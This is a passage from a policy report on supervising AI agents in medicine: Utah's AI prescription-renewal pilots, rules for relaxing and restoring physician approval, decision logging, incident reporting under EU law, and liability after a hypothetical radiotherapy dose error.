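In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The 11 members who signed the letter argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and of whether the drug still works. They warned that without this assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

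The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave AP the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed. He was speaking for himself, not the board.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. Officials added that the AI asks about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and that the office can change or cancel the pilot. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and invited it to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

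Physician approval is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it does not address the board's objection to the later stages, where a patient may take the drug before a physician has reviewed the case. The memorandum has the same weakness, because it treats physician review in the first stage as one reason not to require access to a patient's full record, although the purpose of the pilot is to phase that review out.

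The state responded to some of the clinical concerns. In May, the office proposed that before each renewal, Doctronic ask patients on the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures. A yes to any question would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file, a visit to a physician after about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year. For steroids, the office proposed banning autonomous renewal of short courses and requiring regular visits for patients on long-term prednisone. These conditions address much of Smith's concern, but a patient with a slowly bleeding ulcer may have no symptoms to report.

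The board now has a working group that meets with the office. The board was also involved earlier in Nolla's case, meeting with the company before the state approved its pilot. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. This makes the reviews partly independent of the company, which Doctronic's early data were not.

### The case from access to care

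Supporters of the pilots compare AI prescribing with what patients would otherwise get, which is sometimes no treatment. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its agreement, says that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least some areas. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment may go without them. The office also cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

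The pilots could also make treatment cheaper. Zinsmaster reported that Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine. A visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. According to Nolla, patients in Utah wait 61 days on average for a dermatologist, and 11 counties have none.

The estimate of deaths is a poor guide to how many the pilot could prevent. People also miss medication because they forget it, cannot afford it or dislike the side effects. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription, but he counted cost as friction.

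The office also considered allowing renewals only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's full health record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. It warned that this rule could exclude people without a regular doctor, whom the pilot might help most. It recommended that Doctronic offer both record retrieval and the appointment, and note why patients decline. It argued that a compulsory record would add little safety given the restricted drug list and the physician review in the first stage, that other ways of renewing prescriptions rely on similarly limited information, and that the pilot would produce valuable data. The office pointed out that pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. It conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face, and that missing records matter most in chronic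 disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers.

Better access is a convincing reason to offer online renewals, but a less convincing reason to remove the physician. In the first stage, patients can already apply at any hour without travelling, and a physician approves the request remotely. Removing that step saves only the time and cost of the review. The state could measure both by comparing waiting times and prices between the first and second stages. If physicians usually respond within an hour, patients gain little from skipping the review. If patients wait for days because too few physicians are available, some may run out of medicine, and reviewing low-risk renewals afterwards would be easier to justify.

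### Granting autonomy only for some cases

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes dividing cases between AI and clinicians instead of reducing oversight of all cases over time. The AI would act alone on a defined subset and support a clinician on the rest, with set criteria to determine which cases it may handle alone. The paper applies these criteria to a tool for histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. It argues that dividing cases this way could save clinicians' time and achieve better results overall than existing ways of combining people and AI.

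Utah's pilots already do some of this through drug lists and hard stops, and Doctronic's pilot comes closer to the proposal because each medication group can advance separately. The main difference is that a purely staged system is based on the assumption that all permitted cases will eventually need less review as evidence accumulates. With defined subsets, a hospital can keep prior approval permanently for blood thinners while removing it for antihistamines.

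Reducing prior approval in stages depends on sorting cases correctly. Software can reliably check a patient's age or the name of a drug, but it can't as easily establish that a patient is "stable", especially if the only evidence is what the patient typed into a chatbot. A hospital should therefore base its criteria on facts that software outside the agent can check, and send a case to a clinician if any of those facts is missing. The agent should not decide alone whether a case is simple enough for it to handle.

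The hospital in Sacramento could combine both approaches. It could start with the blood tests before each chemotherapy cycle, because an extra test does little harm. The oncologist would first approve each order, then review all orders at the end of the day, and later review only a sample. A missing test can be dangerous, so software should also check every day that each patient due for chemotherapy has one.

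The choice of cancer drug would stay under prior approval no matter how well the agent performed on blood tests. Utah's office applies a similar principle when it selects pilots. It is less willing to test a system the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo.

### Returning to prior approval

Before relaxing prior approval, a hospital should set the conditions for restoring it, because staff who come to depend on the time saved may be reluctant to go back. Utah has set such conditions for pilots that diagnose and treat, including Nolla's. The company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous prescribing, and physicians again review every case. Doctronic's agreement leaves more to the discretion of the office, which can demand a plan to correct a problem or end the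 agreement at any time.

For the blood tests in Sacramento, or any other action that no longer needs prior approval, the hospital could restore it when one of these things happens:

- The agent's action may have seriously harmed a patient, or would have done so if someone had not noticed by chance.
- The agent carries out an action that a hard stop should have blocked.
- The vendor changes the model, its instructions or its data sources, or the hospital extends the agent's task.
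- Reviewers fall behind, so that the hospital no longer knows how the agent is performing.
- Disagreements in the monthly sample exceed a limit set in advance.

A single case is enough for the first two conditions. A 10% sample can easily miss 20 errors, so any error that is found may be one of many.

The limit on disagreements has to allow for chance. Suppose reviewers check 100 of the agent's actions a month and normally disagree with 5% of them. If the hospital restores prior approval whenever they disagree with ten or more in a month, it will do so unnecessarily in about 3% of months. If the true disagreement rate rises to 15%, reviewers will reach that limit in about 94% of months. With a lower limit, the hospital would detect smaller increases but have more false alarms.

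How much prior approval the hospital restores after an error depends on the cause. If the agent misjudges one drug, it may be enough to restore prior approval for that drug and similar ones. If it confuses two patients' records, the fault could affect every action, so the hospital should restore prior approval for all of them.

Returning to full review also takes staff. If an agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and each review takes three minutes, a 10% sample requires five hours of a physician's time a month and full review requires 50. A hospital that has reassigned its reviewers must be able to call them back, or slow the agent down and give priority to patients who are about to run out of medicine. It also needs time to review the renewals nobody checked, which at 10% sampling is 900 for each month the fault went unnoticed.

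## Recording approvals, reporting harm and assigning liability

When an agent's mistake harms a patient, restoring prior approval protects later patients, but the hospital in Lyon still has to find out where the error began and who else it affected. The patient may also want compensation. The investigation and any compensation claim both depend on records that four organisations keep separately.

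### What a record of a decision should contain

After an AI incident, investigators have to establish what data the system received, what it produced, who saw the output, how they interpreted it and what they did next, according to Infor.pl's Polish legal news article *AI popełniła poważny błąd* (July 2026). The hospital in Lyon needs more detail than this for a treatment action.

| Part of the record | What to store | Question it helps to answer |
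|---|---|---|
| Plan version | The plan and its digest; the versions of the agent, its language model and the planning software | Did the patient receive the plan the doctor approved? |
| Evidence shown | A copy of the approver's screen, including warnings and gaps | Could she have seen that the scan was old? |
| Approver | Name, licence and role; whether she approved, edited, rejected or escalated | Did she have the authority to decide? |
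| Time spent | When she opened and closed the plan; how many others she reviewed in that session | Did she have time for a careful review? |
| Changes after approval | Every later version, who or what made it, and any new approval | Did someone alter the plan without telling her? |
| Each handover | Sender, recipient, time, data and permissions sent; the recipient's original report | Which organisation introduced the error? |

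The copy of the screen matters because the patient's file shows only that a result existed, not that the doctor saw it. If a dose plan was open for only twenty seconds before approval, that is strong evidence that nobody reviewed it properly, but ten minutes may mean that the doctor took a phone call. If managers use these times to rank doctors, some will leave plans open to look thorough, so the hospital should use the data only for investigations and workload checks.

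The organisations also need a shared case number and synchronised clocks. Otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether Utrecht revised a plan before or after the approval in Lyon. The contract should require each organisation to send the hospital its part of the record when the task ends.

### How long to keep the logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what logs must contain at a minimum, including the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. The text reproduced by Osborne Clarke contains no such list for medical devices. A log could therefore arguably comply without showing who approved a dose plan or how long they took.

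Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short for radiotherapy, which can damage the heart years later. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

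French hospitals generally keep medical records for 20 years after a patient's last stay. The hospital in Lyon should keep the items in the table with the medical record for the same period, or longer if a claim is still possible. It can delete routine technical logs sooner, which is consistent with the GDPR's rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary.

### Reporting under device law and the AI Act

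The MDR already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national authority. They have 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if a patient has died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar reporting deadlines for high-risk systems in general, but for medical devices it limits reports to breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing (2025) presents this limit as a way to avoid duplicate reporting. The company in Boston would therefore report a dose error under the MDR. It might also have to report under the AI Act if an investigation found that the agent chose old scans more often for patients of one ethnic group.

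The hospital's own duty under the Act is less clear. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act doesn't settle whether the exception for devices narrows this duty too, so informing them all is safer. In draft guidance open for comment until November 2025, the European Commission interpreted "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules.

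Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, including how they interact with other AI systems where relevant. The company can add this to the monitoring plan the MDR already requires. It would have to track what happens to its agent's requests, because an old scan does harm only once Utrecht has planned a dose from it.

Articles 72 and 73 belong to a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026, but both cover only high-risk systems. On the most sensible reading, neither article affects the agent until the postponed rules for devices start in August 2028.

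### One dose error in Lyon

Suppose the agent sends Utrecht the scan from before chemotherapy and nobody notices. The radiation oncologist approves the plan, and the patient completes six weeks of radiotherapy. Two months later, the patient comes to hospital short of breath. A new scan shows inflammation in lung tissue that contained no tumour when radiotherapy began, and the radiation oncologist discovers that the plan was based on the old scan.

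That day, while doctors treat the inflammation, the hospital withdraws the agent's permission to request dose plans. It also stops the agent from drafting drug orders, because an agent that picks old scans may pick old blood results too. It calls Utrecht, which has to halt pending requests and confirm that it has. Staff then search for other plans based on outdated scans. For patients partway through radiotherapy, a physicist and the radiation oncologist check the plan before the next session, since a long interruption can let a tumour regrow.

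The hospital also informs the company, its representative in the EU and the laboratory. The company warns its other customers. Everyone preserves their logs, and the company keeps a working copy of the version that made the error. Under the MDR, the company must inform the authority before altering the device in a way that could affect the investigation.

The hospital reports the incident to the French medicines and devices agency and, because it involves radiotherapy, to the nuclear safety and radiation protection authority. The company sends its own report under the MDR. It has to report once a link with its product is reasonably possible, even if it believes the hospital should have checked the scan's date. It can send an incomplete report first. French law also requires the hospital to tell the patient the circumstances and causes of the harm within 15 days of discovering it.

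### Who can stop which part

| What has to stop | Who can stop it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's work for Lyon | The hospital's records administrator | Tasks already with Utrecht or the laboratory |
| The agent at every hospital | The company in Boston | Treatment under orders already sent |
| Dose planning | The centre in Utrecht | Treatment under plans already delivered |
| Interpretation of sequencing | The laboratory in Boston | Drug choices that relied on earlier interpretations |
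| One patient's treatment | The doctor in charge, or staff at the treatment machine | The agent's work for other patients |
| Sale of the agent in the EU | The company, or a national authority | Use by hospitals that already have it |

The last row depends on whether the system is withdrawn or recalled. Under the AI Act, a "withdrawal" stops a system from reaching new customers, while a "recall" takes it out of service or disables it for existing ones. After a withdrawal, a hospital that already uses the system therefore still has to decide whether to switch it off.

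No party can stop all of these at once. The hospital should keep one person on call who has the authority to suspend the agent and has contact details for everyone in the table. It can test the arrangement by sending a practice stop request and timing the replies.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, expressly including software, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date from 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products.

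A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. The patient in Lyon could argue that a safe agent would not send a pre-chemotherapy scan without a warning. The company might reply that its instructions told hospitals to check the scan's date.

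The company is outside the EU, so its importer and authorised representative are also liable, which gives the patient someone to sue in Europe. The supplier of the language model is also liable if its model was the defective component. The company can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. It can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states can remove this defence.

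A patient can rarely prove how an agent chose a scan. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the company fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

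The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions. The company has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so it is unclear what happens if it lawfully deleted its logs after six months. This is another reason for the hospital to keep copies.

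Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and the Dutch one was in parliament, but France had not published one. A patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until France passes its law, the patient in Lyon therefore depends on existing French rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

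### Claims against the hospital, doctors and Utrecht

The directive does not normally make the hospital liable, because the hospital only uses the agent and does not make or sell it. That could change if the hospital built or substantially modified the agent.

Patients treated in a French public hospital normally sue the hospital, not the doctor, and have to show fault, such as a failure to check the scan. French courts have also held public hospitals liable without fault for defective equipment, and the Court of Justice accepted this approach in 2011 in a case about a heated mattress that burned a patient. Courts could extend the same reasoning to an AI agent.

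The centre in Utrecht provides a professional service, so its liability probably depends on whether its physicist was careless. If the request omitted the date of the last chemotherapy cycle, the physicist has a good defence. If it included the date, the hospital could try to recover part of the compensation from the centre.

### Malpractice and product liability in the United States

In Sacramento, the patient would have to show that a doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. In *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, Sermo, which runs an online network for physicians, describes American case law on medical AI as thin in 2026. It expects courts to ask whether the doctor evaluated the AI's output critically and whether a similarly trained doctor would have made the same decision.

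California bars most hospitals from employing doctors, so a claim against a hospital may have to rest on the hospital's own negligence, such as giving an oncologist ten minutes to review forty chemotherapy orders.

The outcome of a claim against the company in Boston is harder to predict than it would be in the EU, because American product liability is mostly state law and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, but only as far as they concerned the app's design. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective.

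The company could also argue that it warned the oncologist, since makers of prescription drugs and devices generally have to warn the doctor rather than the patient. FDA premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, while 510(k) clearance generally does not. Software that is not a device goes through neither process, so it does not have the protection that premarket approval gives.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

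In the oldest experiment, which is also the closest to treatment planning, Kevin Tobia and colleagues showed 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios, according to HealthExec. In each scenario, an AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose, the physician accepted or rejected it, and the patient suffered harm. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that participants judged physicians who accepted standard advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting unusual advice gave physicians no comparable protection.

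In more recent experiments, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 adults two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. According to a summary by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

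Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told about the AI's mistakes. The share who sided against the radiologist fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports a similar effect when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. About a third of participants sided against the radiologist once they knew how often the AI wrongly gave a scan the all-clear.

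The way a doctor works with the AI can also affect liability. In a study published in March 2026, mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist overlooked a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who read the scan once than one who read it twice. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports a sample of 282. An oncologist who records her own choice before seeing the agent's might gain similar protection, but the study did not cover treatment plans.

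All three experiments suggest a risk for oversight, although they used written cases and most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides them. A doctor who expects jurors to punish her for overruling an agent that turns out to be right has a reason to accept plans she doubts. The hospital can reduce this pressure by recording her reasons for rejecting a plan and keeping the agent's measured error rates from that time.

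### Whether the approver takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas this person protects the technology and its makers. The radiation oncologist in Lyon could be in this position. She did not choose the agent, design the screen that hid the scan's date or decide how many plans she had to review, but her name is on the approval. Blaming her would also leave the screen unchanged for the next doctor.

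Defenders of a named approver reply that without one, everyone involved can avoid responsibility. The company can blame the hospital's data, the hospital can blame Utrecht's plan, and Utrecht can blame the request it received. A named doctor can explain the decision to the patient, and because she knows she will have to, she has a reason to check the plan closely and refuse it if it is doubtful.

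This is a good argument for naming the approver, but the hospital should also record who bought the agent, who set the time for each review and who decided what the screen shows. The company and Utrecht should name the people who released the software and checked the plan. The radiation oncologist is then accountable for what she could see and change.

The new directive supports this division, because a manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If the agent was defective, the company would owe the patient full compensation even though a doctor signed the plan, but it could try to recover some of the money from the hospital. The hospital should therefore reject any contract term that makes it reimburse the company for every plan or order a clinician has approved.
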